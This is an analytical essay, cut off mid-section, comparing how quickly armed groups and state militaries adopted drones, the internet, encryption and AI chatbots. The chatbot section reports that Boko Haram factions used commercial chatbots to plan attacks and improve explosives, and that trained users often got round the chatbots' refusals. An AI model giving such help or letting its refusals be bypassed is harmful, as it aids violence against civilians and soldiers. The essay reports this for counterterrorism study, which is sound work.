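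Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas since 2014, and its volunteers had flown drones there from the start, but mass adoption came only after the 2022 invasion. The need became urgent when the army faced a much stronger invader and, from 2023, ran short of artillery shells, for which FPV drones were a cheap substitute. The government changed its rules after that pressure had built up. These dates only partly support the common view that war removes red tape and that peacetime armies could match Ukraine by removing it themselves.

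The United States relaxed its rules without that pressure, and the first batch still took eleven months to arrive, so rules explain some of the delay, but probably less than critics of procurement suppose. Armies also accept less reliable weapons when the need is urgent. Ukrainian units badly needed more firepower, so they flew drones that often failed. American officers who issued the same drones in peacetime would have to explain the failures to Congress. This is consistent with Hariri and Wingender's finding that states at war adopt weapons about two and a half years sooner, although they studied larger equipment.

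### African states bought bigger drones

African governments have mostly signed deals for larger drones such as the Turkish TB2, and few for cheap quadcopters, according to a 2025 article by Raphael Parens, Marcel Plichta and Christopher Faulkner for West Point's Modern War Institute. A typical TB2 package has six aircraft, ground control stations and other support equipment. At least 31 African governments have acquired military drones over the past two decades, Allen reports, and since 2020 they have signed at least 15 purchase agreements a year. Turkey is the largest supplier, with 32 agreements, 28 of them since 2021. China has 27 and Israel 18.

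TB2 sales grew after the drones helped the government in Tripoli defeat an offensive by its Libyan rivals in 2020. Ethiopia's government also used drones from several countries to turn back Tigrayan forces that had advanced to within 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa. The Tigrayans had no drones of their own and little air defence, so their moving troops and long supply lines were easy targets from the air.

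Drones have been much less useful against insurgents who scatter and hide among civilians. Recorded drone strikes in Africa rose from 31 in 2020 to 484 in 2024, but Parens and his co-authors find that they did not decisively change any of the long-running wars. Mali's army got no warning from reconnaissance drones before its defeat at Tinzaouaten in July 2024. In 2022 Togo apologised for a strike that killed seven civilians its forces had mistaken for jihadists. *Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen* (Schlindwein 2026) reports that combat drones have killed thousands of civilians in Sudan.

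Governments had several reasons to prefer large drones. A TB2 can cover distances that a quadcopter can't, which matters in a country as big as Mali. Large drones also bring prestige, and Djibouti paraded its new TB2 during independence celebrations in 2022. According to research cited in the Modern War Institute article, drones appeal to insecure rulers because loyal officers can supervise them from a central base. Rulers would lose that control if every platoon had quadcopters. This may be partly why governments that fear coups were slow to issue quadcopters, though nobody appears to have tested this.

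Armed groups in the Sahel, meanwhile, took up the small drones that their governments had neglected. The armies' TB2s were of little use against these drones, because a TB2 can bomb a convoy but can't stop a quadcopter from dropping a grenade on a checkpoint. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that governments will need several layers of defence.

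The divide between states with large drones and armed groups with small ones was less clear in Sudan. The state arms manufacturer unveiled an FPV attack drone, the Kamin-25, in 2023, the same year that Ukraine introduced FPV drones. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, had no air force but acquired Chinese CH-4s, which are medium-altitude combat drones, and Serbian models that the United Arab Emirates supplied. The army still carried out more than 90 per cent of the country's recorded drone strikes, according to Allen. An armed group with a wealthy sponsor can get large drones, and a state with its own arms industry can make small ones quickly.

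### First use and scale

The table shows how long after January 2013 each of four forces began using small commercial drones for any purpose, and the largest scale each is known to have reached.

| Force | First use | Lag | Largest known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | 2013 or 2014 | 0 to 1.3 years | 60 to 100 armed attacks a month in spring 2017 |
| Ukraine | 2014, by volunteers | 1 to 2 years | Over a million drones a year from 2024 |
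| US Army | By August 2017 | Up to 4.6 years | 12,080 attack drones accepted by September 2026 |
| JNIM | September 2023 | 10.7 years | 187 attacks in just over three years |

Ukraine's forces were nearly as quick to start using small drones as the Islamic State, and the US Army was far quicker than JNIM, even accounting for JNIM's formation only in 2017. Only the quickest armed groups can therefore safely be described as faster than state militaries at first use. The case that armed groups were faster is stronger for attacks, since the Islamic State was dropping bombs from consumer drones by early 2017, about nine years before the Pentagon received its first large order of small attack drones.

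States overtake armed groups in the number of drones they use. The last column counts attacks in some rows and drones in others, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to matter. A million drones a year is more than 2,700 a day, while JNIM and the separatist FLA together carried out 235 recorded attacks in more than three years. Supply accounts for much of the difference. The Sahel's groups struggle to replace the aircraft they lose in training, while Ukraine has factories, state contracts and repair workshops, so its pilots can replace the drones they crash.

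Integration is the hardest part of drone adoption to buy. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers trained at Hohenfels in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, and the Ukrainians outperformed them. Horowitz was not surprised, because the Ukrainians had spent four and a half years building skills that training in the United States can't reproduce. The US Army has since begun bringing Ukrainians into its units as teachers, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026). Like the FLA, the Army is getting know-how from people who learned in combat, but it can then pass the lessons on through permanent schools.

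## The internet and encryption

Militias and armies could buy small drones from the same shops at the same time, but states had the internet and strong encryption for decades before civilians did. The spread of these two technologies shows how quickly armed groups catch up when states have a long lead.

### Websites and forums

The US Department of Defense paid for the network that grew into the internet, and its first computers exchanged messages in 1969. In 1983 the Pentagon moved its operational traffic to a separate military network. Sources disagree about when outsiders could join. Weimann (2004) says commercial users arrived in the late 1980s, while Scrivens and Conway (2020), in *The roles of 'old' and 'new' media tools and technologies*, date public access to 1991. The later date is the better starting point because the World Wide Web opened to the public that year and most armed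 groups first went online with a website.

Part of the American far right was online even earlier. By 1984 Louis Beam, a white nationalist who wanted supporters to fight without central leadership, ran a bulletin board that anyone with a computer and a modem could dial into. Callers could read propaganda, leave messages and look up the addresses of people listed as enemies. The board was not part of the internet, and few people owned a modem, so it probably reached a small audience.

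Armed movements began publishing websites in the mid-1990s. Weimann found that about half of the 30 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations had one in 1998, so the median listed group took about seven years to publish a site after the web opened to the public in 1991. His statement that virtually all groups were online by 2000 is harder to accept, because Tsfati and Weimann (2002) searched for hundreds of organisations by name and found sites from 14 of them in January 1998 and only 18 four years later.

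Later website counts are much larger but are a poor measure of adoption. The United States Institute of Peace's *Terror on the Internet by Gabriel Weimann, April Publication* (2006) gives more than 4,800 sites, up from 12 in 1998. *Al-Qa`ida's Extensive Use of the Internet* gives about 5,600 for al-Qaeda alone, but this includes blogs and chat rooms, many of them probably run by sympathisers.

The early sites carried a group's history, its leaders' biographies and its version of the news, and visitors could do little except read. Whine (1999), in *Cyberspace*, observed that extremists of all kinds used the internet to communicate and were "poised to use it for command and control". They took about another sixteen years to use it that way on any scale.

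Al-Qaeda launched its first website, Alneda, in the late 1990s. After US officials had it taken down, the site changed its name and address every few days because members of the public kept complaining to its hosting companies. In August 2002 an American who ran pornographic websites took over its address for five days. Al-Qaeda and its supporters then relied more on password-protected forums, where users supplied much of the material and the loss of one site mattered less.

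Scrivens and Conway report that five to eight popular jihadist forums were working between 2004 and 2009, and describe the global movement as virtually headquartered there. The year 2004 is a reasonable date for effective use of the internet, because that May al-Qaeda in Iraq filmed the murder of an American hostage, Nicholas Berg, to publish it online, and the video drew worldwide attention. Use was routine by 2012 at the latest, when the researcher Aaron Zelin explained in PBS's *Jihadi Chat Rooms Say C U L8R* that forum administrators got their material directly from the media arms of al-Qaeda's branches around the world.

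### Social media and online attack handlers

Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American preacher in al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, was the group's most successful early user of social media. He posted sermons on YouTube and kept a blog, and one count cited in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* links his videos and writings to about 90 known extremists in the United States and Europe. The count does not measure how many of them would have stayed peaceful without his work. Awlaki exchanged emails with a few followers, but mostly he published general calls for violence and left his audience to act on them.

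As late as 2013, Zelin thought Twitter was unlikely to replace the forums because it could not match their sense of authenticity and exclusivity. Between September and December 2014, supporters of the Islamic State ran more than 46,000 Twitter accounts, with an average of 1,000 followers. About 42,000 foreigners from over 120 countries travelled to join militant groups in Iraq and Syria. *Virtual Plotters* attributes this partly to the Islamic State's online work. How much that work contributed is hard to judge, because the group also held territory and dominated the news.

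Al-Qaeda moved to social media more slowly than the Islamic State. *From message boards to TikTok* (Ayad, 2024) describes al-Qaeda's approach as top-down, whereas unofficial supporters carried the Islamic State's material onto new platforms. This fits Horowitz's view that older organisations find change harder. But far-right users also stayed on forums, and the largest far-right forum, Stormfront, had more than 12.5 million posts by August 2018. Scrivens and Conway think both cyberattacks and younger members' preference for social media shrank the jihadist forums, so al-Qaeda's attachment to forums is only part of the explanation.

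The Islamic State's main innovation was the online handler, a member who found sympathisers abroad, encouraged them and advised them on attacks without meeting them. The group placed handlers in the division that ran its foreign attacks and assigned them to regions by nationality and language. Handlers did remotely much of what local networks had once done in person, just as Ukrainian instructors later taught drone pilots in Mali remotely.

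Junaid Hussain, a British hacker, was the first handler to become widely known. *Virtual Plotters* links him to eight attack plots in the United States, Britain and Australia between May and August 2015. None of the planned attacks killed anyone except the attackers, and police arrested most of the other plotters. *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* examines American cases more systematically and finds that handlers had some part in at least eight (21 per cent) of the 38 plots and attacks inspired by the Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017. Six of those eight were in 2015. The total rises to 14 cases involving 19 people when it includes people whom handlers helped in other ways, such as with travel.

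Handlers had more success in Europe. In July 2016 two men in Germany carried out attacks that wounded about 20 people while exchanging encrypted messages with the Islamic State, and the authorities had no advance warning. One attacker was losing his nerve and might have given up if his handler had not urged him on. In France, investigators linked the handler Rachid Kassim to two attacks that killed three people that summer. He may also have orchestrated more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016.

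Mid-2016 is therefore a reasonable date for when handlers became effective, ten years after Twitter opened. The attacks they guided were still much less deadly than those by teams that trained and planned in person, such as the team that killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. But using a handler takes very few resources, so a group can accept many failures.

### How governments responded online

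Governments were slow to respond to this material. According to Scrivens and Conway, many policymakers noticed extremists' use of the internet only when the Islamic State began releasing videos of its killings in summer 2014, thirty years after Beam's bulletin board. Specialists had noticed much earlier, and in 2006 the US State Department set up a small team to argue with jihadist sympathisers online. It later created a Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications, whose duties President Barack Obama set out in an executive order in September 2011. A second order in March 2016 replaced the center with the Global Engagement Center.

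Counting from 1991, the lag was 15 years to first use and 20 to routine use. The government had little reason to argue with jihadists online before the attacks of September 2001, and counting from then, the lags were 5 and 10 years. Armed groups usually lose a capability when their experts die or leave, but a state can also lose one in a budget vote. Congress let the center's authority lapse in December 2024, and the State Department closed its successor office the following April.

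Nobody has clearly shown that the American messages persuaded many people, so the United States may have made counter-propaganda routine before it was effective. China organised online persuasion slightly sooner than the United States. Its authorities were paying people to post favourable comments by about 2005, though mainly to influence their own citizens. The British Army organised later, forming the 77th Brigade for influence operations in 2015.

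Suspending the Islamic State's accounts worked better than arguing against its propaganda. Twitter and other companies began to resist the group seriously around the middle of 2015, about a year after its videos drew worldwide attention. Twitter suspended more than 1.2 million accounts for terrorist content between August 2015 and December 2017. A 2016 study by J.M. Berger and Heather Perez found that users who came back under similar names struggled to regain their followers. Governments put pressure on the companies, which controlled the accounts, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, opened a unit in July 2015 to report such material.

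Removal was less successful against groups with their own websites. In June 2024 Europol and several governments took down key Islamic State sites, one of which had averaged more than 83,000 visitors a month. Ayad reports that the main sites of al-Shabaab and of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch stayed online. Al-Shabaab's site had only 941 visitors a month, so it was probably a lower priority.

### From secret codes to ordinary apps

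End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Older messaging services scrambled a message on its way to the company's computers, where the company could read it and hand it to police with a court order. With end-to-end encryption, the recipient's phone has two linked keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays on the phone, can unlock it. The company can't read the messages it passes on, but it can usually see who contacted whom and when. Anyone who gets into either phone can read the messages.

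Governments had strong encryption almost to themselves for most of the twentieth century. Armies enciphered their radio traffic by machine in the Second World War, and British intelligence worked out the idea behind public-key encryption in the early 1970s but kept it secret. American researchers published the same idea in 1976. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, free software that let private citizens encrypt messages and files, and it spread abroad despite American export controls. *How Terrorists Use Encryption* describes PGP's encryption as no weaker than the military's and dates the software to the mid-1990s, which may better reflect when it became widespread. After PGP, states' advantage lay in secure equipment, trained users and careful handling of keys.

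A few militants encrypted material early. Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, kept encrypted files on a laptop that Philippine police seized in January 1995. Al-Qaeda did not release its own program, Mujahideen Secrets, until early 2007, and released a second version in January 2008. The developers put a simpler interface on PGP's code because writing sound encryption themselves would have been too hard. Awlaki used the program in 2009 to communicate with followers in the West.

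In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance. *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 1* (2014), by the security company Recorded Future, found that three jihadist organisations released major new encryption tools within three to five months. Snowden's revelations may have prompted these releases, but al-Qaeda had been moving towards encryption for years because press reports described how American intercepts had exposed its plots, and the three organisations were also competing with one another.

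Ordinary apps soon made these programs much less useful. Telegram, which launched in 2013, was among the first popular apps to offer end-to-end encryption, and WhatsApp began to introduce it in November 2014. Hussain was using an encrypted app by 2015. That May, he and one of the gunmen in an attack in Garland, Texas, exchanged 109 messages on the morning of the attack, and the FBI could not read them.

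Armies already had their own encryption systems, in which a security agency approves the equipment and controls the keys. These systems are less convenient than an app, and soldiers can't use them to reach people who lack the equipment. In January 2020 commanders in the US 82nd Airborne Division told soldiers in the Middle East to use the commercial encrypted apps Signal and Wickr on their government phones.

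Official use of commercial encrypted apps remains contested. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed imminent air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. Signal's encryption worked, but it could not protect the chat from someone a member had added. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's messages could have endangered American pilots. Sweden's armed forces, by contrast, adopted Signal in 2025 for unclassified calls and messages.

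### The lags compared

A question mark in the table means that sources disagree about a date or that the date depends on what counts as use. The number in brackets is the lag from the year in the second column.

| Technology and actor | Counted from | First use | Effective use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet as a network, US military | 1991? | 1969 (22 years before) | By 1983? (8 years before) | 1983? (8 years before) |
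| Internet for publicity, armed groups | 1991? | Mid-1990s (about 4 years) | 2004? (13 years) | By 2012 (up to 21 years) |
| Online counter-propaganda, US government | 1991? | 2006? (15 years) | Not shown | 2011? (20 years), since closed |
| Strong encryption, armed groups | 1991? | 1995? (4 years) | 2010? (19 years) | Not shown |
| Strong encryption, major militaries | 1991? | Decades before | Decades before | Second World War? (about 50 years before) |
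| Encrypted apps, Islamic State | 2013 | By May 2015 (about 2 years) | July 2016 (3 years) | Not shown |
| Encrypted apps, US military | 2013 | By January 2020 (about 6 years) | Not shown | None for classified messages |

The date with the least support is 2010, for armed groups' effective use of encryption. It rests on the case of Rajib Karim, a British Airways employee who plotted with Awlaki. As far as is known, Western agencies could not read his messages as he sent them, but police deciphered them after his arrest and used them to convict him. If effective use requires messages to stay secret, the date is 2015 or 2016.

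Armed groups had a clear lead in only two rows, publicity and encrypted apps, where states had less need to hurry. Governments could already reach the public through television and newspapers, which rarely covered armed groups favourably, and an army with certified radios gained less from Telegram than a handler in Syria did. The Islamic State's first-use lag for apps was about two years, close to its lag for consumer drones, while al-Qaeda took 16 years to release its own encryption program.

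Routine use of encryption was uncommon even in the Islamic State. Reda Hame, a French recruit, trained in Syria for several weeks in June 2015 and learned an elaborate method for sending encrypted messages. When police questioned him that August, he had forgotten the passwords and the names of the websites he was supposed to use. The Paris attackers that November had an encrypted app on at least one phone but relied largely on ordinary phones and meetings in person. The Islamic State also kept using print. It published a weekly newspaper on paper in its territory from about July 2015 and did not put it online until that December.

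### When the product became easy

Armed groups gained most from encryption when it became easy for everyone to use. The encryption program Mujahideen Secrets required users to enter keys by hand, and *Virtual Plotters* describes it as clunky. Telegram and WhatsApp managed the keys automatically, so new recruits needed no training in encryption. A report by the security firm Flashpoint, summarised in eWeek's *How Jihadists Use Privacy, Encryption Tools to Avoid Detection*, found that jihadists' tools were similar to those privacy advocates use.

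The size of the audience mattered as much as the software. Facebook grew from 608 million monthly users at the end of 2010 to nearly 1.4 billion four years later, and Twitter grew from 54 million to 288 million. Awlaki, who died in 2011, could not have reached as many people on these platforms as the Islamic State did in 2014, however skilled he was. The number of ordinary users of a communications technology is therefore a better early sign that armed groups will use it effectively than the date it was invented.

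Easy-to-use apps helped some armed groups more than others. Al-Qaeda could download the same apps as the Islamic State, but it ran no operation on the scale of the one run by the Islamic State's handlers, who had the support of a formal division.

A social media company can suspend a propagandist's account, but nobody can withdraw encryption in the same way, because a program that people have already copied will keep working even if the company that wrote it shuts down. *Banning Encryption to Stop Terrorists* reports that a basic search found more than 180 messaging apps, 31 of them with licences that let anyone copy or modify the code.

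### Why some groups held back

Going online exposed armed groups to surveillance and infiltration. Hussain usually met recruits on Twitter, where a single message to him could attract the authorities, even if the conversation later moved to an encrypted app. A drone strike killed him in August 2015, after British agents reportedly found him through his messaging app. Targeted strikes had killed two other members of his circle by the end of 2016. Another handler, Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, introduced a recruit in Virginia to a supposed accomplice who was an FBI informant.

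Fear of such exposure slowed adoption. *How Terrorists Use Encryption* identifies distrust as the main limit on militants' use of commercial tools, since rumours spread that the apps contained backdoors for intelligence agencies. Al-Qaeda's own software attracted similar rumours. Recorded Future's *Al-Qaeda Encryption Technology Part 2* found signs of malware in Mujahideen Secrets, but concluded that these signs probably came from the way antivirus companies collect and copy one another's reports.

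Forums had the same problem. Jihadica, a research blog on jihadism, summarises an insider's claim that Saudi intelligence bought one of the early Arabic forums. The insider also complained that passwords kept out newcomers and encouraged cliques. In 2002 some jihadist websites accused another of being a CIA front, partly because it stayed online while others disappeared. The suspicion had some basis, since intelligence agencies did sometimes prefer to leave sites running so that they could watch the users.

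Osama bin Laden is the strongest example of a leader avoiding the internet. The house in Pakistan where US forces killed him in May 2011 had no telephone or internet connection, and couriers carried his messages. This made him harder to find, but it slowed his communication with al-Qaeda's branches, and the Americans eventually found the house by following a courier.

Distrust of encryption software could also make a group less secure. Karim had PGP on his computer but apparently did not use it for his messages, perhaps because he feared that Western agencies could break it. He used his own complicated system instead and left the information needed to decode it on the same computer, which let the police read his messages.

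Documented cases probably understate how often fear prevented adoption, because court records describe people who used a tool and made a mistake, and groups that avoided the tool leave little evidence. Fear does not always delay adoption, however. The intercepts that made al-Qaeda cautious about phones also pushed it towards encryption.

State militaries have the same worry, which is why the US Army stopped using DJI drones. The Pentagon could pay for approved replacements, while an armed group without its own engineers had to accept the risk or do without.

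## AI chatbots in armed groups and armies

OpenAI, an American company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was free and answered questions in ordinary language, so an armed group's commander could start using it as soon as a Pentagon staff officer could. This makes adoption speeds easier to compare for chatbots than for drones or encryption, because no army had a working military version decades before the public did.

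*When Boko Haram Learned to Prompt* (Juelich and Field, 2026) argues that Boko Haram and other terrorist groups adopted the most capable AI models faster than most governments did. The available dates support this for regular use by one movement's commanders, but not for first use. The chatbots of 2024 were much better than the original ChatGPT, so counting from its release in November 2022 overstates the adoption delay for any task it could not handle.

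### What former members of Boko Haram described

Most of the evidence that an armed group uses chatbots in its fighting comes from one study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published in July 2026. It covers Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009 and has split into two rival factions, ISWAP and Jamā'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihād (JAS). Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of the two factions. She told a reporter, in an article that MCAC reproduced as *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that such people rarely talk and that she had spent almost a decade on the case.

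Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, and her account is the best source for the dates. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives 2025 and 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. Those earlier dates probably refer to the period the interviewees described, since eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the study covers AI use from 2023 through 2024, with one former member able to speak about 2025. Most of what the interviewees recalled had therefore happened between six months and three years before the interviews.

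Foreign jihadists introduced the factions to chatbots, so knowledge of AI reached them by the same routes as knowledge of drones. Operatives linked to the Islamic State began training ISWAP in person and online around 2023, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes one session for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers brought laptops, helped set up accounts and answered questions afterwards. Different jihadist contacts trained JAS.

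Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people. The teams asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders and taught commanders to use the tools themselves. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and contacts outside Nigeria helped them pay for subscriptions. The chatbots sometimes refused requests, but former members said that trained users could often get round the refusals.

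Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a team member, who sent an answer back down. In the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich explains that Boko Haram relies heavily on coercion, doesn't trust its foot soldiers, and also restricts their access to phones and the internet.

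Former members described gains at every stage of an operation. Commanders used to send questions about unfamiliar captured equipment to contacts abroad and wait for a reply or a trainer. A chatbot answered at once. Members also credited AI with more effective explosives, better maintenance and useful reviews of failed attacks. One recalled that the group had once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an attack, and said AI had helped it learn when to send only 20.

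ISWAP asked a chatbot how its motorcycles could jump the trenches that protect Nigerian bases, after seeing a similar jump in a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A former member said the riders could cross the trenches in the next attack. Besides the chatbot's instructions, the group needed riders, mechanics and a willingness to accept losses that would end a training programme in most armies.

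Chatbots also gave wrong answers. Former members said they still had to use their own judgement, and some described people dying in experiments after following a chatbot's instructions. Juelich could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the people had carried them out badly. The factions saw their shortage of technical experts as the main limit on what they could get from the tools.

### What the interviews can and can't establish

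Dexter Ingram, a former State Department counterterrorism official, describes the evidence in *The Handler Was the App* as "field testimony, not server logs". People recalling events from two years earlier may misplace dates or attribute to AI something they learned elsewhere. Former commanders may also exaggerate how advanced their group was. But the two factions are rivals with different trainers, and members of both described specialist teams and restricted access, which makes the basic account more likely to be right.

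The dates of the training and the existence of the teams are easier to accept than the benefits. A commander would probably remember whether his faction had an AI team, but he can't know how an attack would have gone without one. For example, a group with no chatbot to advise it might still have learned to send fewer fighters after losing 60 men out of 200.

Interviewees said that AI was crucial to arming ISWAP's drones because it gave specific answers after a long period of experiments, internet searches and foreign assistance. But the faction's first armed drone attack also followed the arrival of Islamic State trainers and years of scouting flights, so we can't tell from the attack how much the chatbot contributed.

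Summaries of the study differ on how strong its claims are. HSToday reports that the study neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the study, that several improvements together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. The interviews support HSToday's more cautious account better. To support the stronger claim, a researcher would need to compare the group's attacks before and after the training, ideally also with those of a similar group that had no AI. The two Boko Haram factions can't provide that last comparison because both had AI.

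Even people who take the study seriously expect modest gains. In the discussion by Byman and colleagues, Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorist organisations at American University, put them at perhaps 5 to 20 per cent in some activities and some groups, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. Juelich largely agreed that groups were mostly becoming more efficient, but she argued that small gains can add up until a group overcomes a problem it had been unable to solve for years. She worries that analysts set too high a standard when they look only for weapons nobody has used before. Armed drones were new to ISWAP in 2024, for example, though others had already used them.

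### The sceptics' case

Before the study appeared, most researchers thought that armed groups were making little use of generative AI, which produces text, images and video. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, called adoption "largely ad hoc and experimental". The Islamic State's Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but the method never became established. Supporters, rather than official outlets, produced most of the Islamic State's AI material. Far-right extremists used AI images more widely, though Wells cites an analysis that found generative AI in only about 2 per cent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities in early 2025.

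The most useful part of Wells's argument is his comparison with organised crime. Criminal gangs, many of them old and hierarchical, quickly used AI for fraud, fake identities and cybercrime. The tools are cheap and easy to use, so a lack of money or skill can't fully explain why terrorists were slower. Wells suggests that ideology may be part of the reason, and that many groups may find their existing methods good enough. More convincing messages earn a fraudster more money straight away, but more propaganda may not bring a group any recruits. This resembles the argument that armed groups passed over drones because they had little use for them.

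Other sceptics share Cronin's view that terrorists rarely seek out advanced tools, and add that a chatbot doesn't remove the practical difficulty of carrying out an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects extremists to use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Limited internet access is another obstacle. In Chad, one of the countries around Lake Chad, only about 13 per cent of people were online in early 2025.

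The Boko Haram study answers some of these points. In June 2025 GNET (2025) described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that ISWAP used it to edit video and text. If the former members are right, Islamic State operatives had been training ISWAP for around two years by then. Researchers could see edited videos online but not the questions commanders typed into a chatbot, which armed groups have good reason to hide. A team of five to 20 people also needs only a few internet connections, so low internet access in the surrounding population is a weaker barrier than it appears.

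The study doesn't show that other groups also have hidden AI teams. ASIS International quotes the study's argument that the Islamic State has probably given similar training to other branches, because it shares technical skills across its network. That inference is reasonable, but the study describes the Islamic State as one of the most adaptable armed groups, so it is a poor guide to what typical groups do. The study also doesn't contradict the sceptics' main point about effect, because it didn't measure any effects.

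Individual attackers are a separate source of evidence. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, reports at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. Ingram cites a wider count by Tech Against Terrorism of more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths. That toll includes everyone killed in those attacks, whether or not the chatbot's advice made any difference, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution.

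Wells expected such cases to multiply because, as people replace search engines with chatbots, more plotters will have chatbot conversations on their phones, just as earlier ones had search histories. A rise in cases could therefore reflect wider use of chatbots by the public. A better measure would be the share of all plots that involved AI, compared with the share of people of the same age who use it. Wells also noted that terrorists adopted cryptocurrency slowly when few ordinary people used it, and that AI companies already had hundreds of millions of users. Similarly, encrypted apps became useful to armed groups once they were popular with everyone else.

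### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

The Islamic State has been more active with AI than al-Qaeda, but it has also been wary. In April 2025 one of its media arms, the Qiman Electronic Foundation, published a bilingual guide to AI tools and their dangers, according to BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*. Juelich reports that some jihadist supporters online have argued that AI is un-Islamic, partly because companies train it on Western voices and faces. Meanwhile, the Islamic State's trainers were teaching ISWAP's commanders to use AI, and the commanders evidently asked it practical questions in private despite the public doubts about AI-generated preachers.

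Wells says al-Qaeda has tended to put long-term survival ahead of short-term innovation. He found only isolated examples of AI-generated al-Qaeda material, although accounts that support the group had discussed or promoted the technology. The same contrast appeared when the two movements took up social media. However, not all al-Qaeda sympathisers are as cautious. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

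Al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, al-Shabaab, seems to lag behind Boko Haram in using AI. After a recent trip to Mogadishu, Bacon said that the Somali government had gained more from AI than the group had. The government uses cameras across the city to track vehicles and licence plates, which has made car bombings much harder, and it was about to start monitoring Somali-language social media with AI. American air strikes have made al-Shabaab restrict its own use of phones and the internet. The group is also trying to spread drone skills that some members learned from the Houthis in Yemen, and Bacon doubts that any organisation can easily absorb two new technologies at once.

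Need may also explain some of the difference between branches. Al-Shabaab already produces good propaganda in Somali, Swahili, Arabic and English, while ISKP wants to reach new audiences and so has more use for quick translation. A group's age explains less. Boko Haram dates from the early 2000s, and both its factions, including the older one, JAS, adopted chatbots for operations. Outside contacts, which also predicted which groups took up drones and suicide bombing, fit these cases better.

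### The Pentagon's chatbots

American officers were trying chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. The Pentagon ran several pilots in 2023, some with classified data, and in August it created Task Force Lima to work out where generative AI could help. In September, the Space Force ordered its personnel to stop using web-based generative AI tools on government computers until it had reviewed the security risks, which strongly suggests that some were already using them without waiting for the task force's advice.

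Chatbot use then spread unevenly. In 2024, Marines on a Pacific deployment used generative AI to sift and summarise foreign intelligence material. That June the Air Force opened an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, which ran on the military's own network. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its computers in April 2025 over data security concerns, much as it had stopped its units flying DJI drones eight years earlier. Security reviews slowed adoption, although Horowitz's theory would predict quick adoption because chatbots don't threaten any high-status branch of the armed forces in the way that drones threaten pilots.

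In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first. The Pentagon counted about 80,000 users around the launch, 1.5 million by June 2026 and over 2 million in one week that September.

These counts may not be comparable, because the September figure covers a single week, whereas the June figure may include everyone who had ever logged in. If so, weekly use in June was lower than 1.5 million, and regular use grew faster over the summer than the difference between the two figures. Two million weekly users would be about two-thirds of the people with access. That share is very high for a tool less than a year old, but it includes everyone who opened a chatbot that week, whether or not it improved their work.

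In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make new AI models available within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT received approval only on 31 August 2026, more than seven months after the order and three years and nine months after its public release.

That delay isn't a good test of the 30-day rule, because a product's first security approval will probably take longer than approval of an update to one the Pentagon already uses. The delay also made little practical difference, because staff already had Gemini. Still, a commander in north-east Nigeria who preferred ChatGPT could use it years before an American officer could on GenAI.mil.

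If the Pentagon meets the deadline, its delay in getting access to new models will fall from years to a month, close to that of an armed group that waits for a trainer or team member to try the new version. Even with access, sergeants will still have to learn what the model does well, and the Pentagon will have to decide which mistakes it can tolerate.

### Other armies

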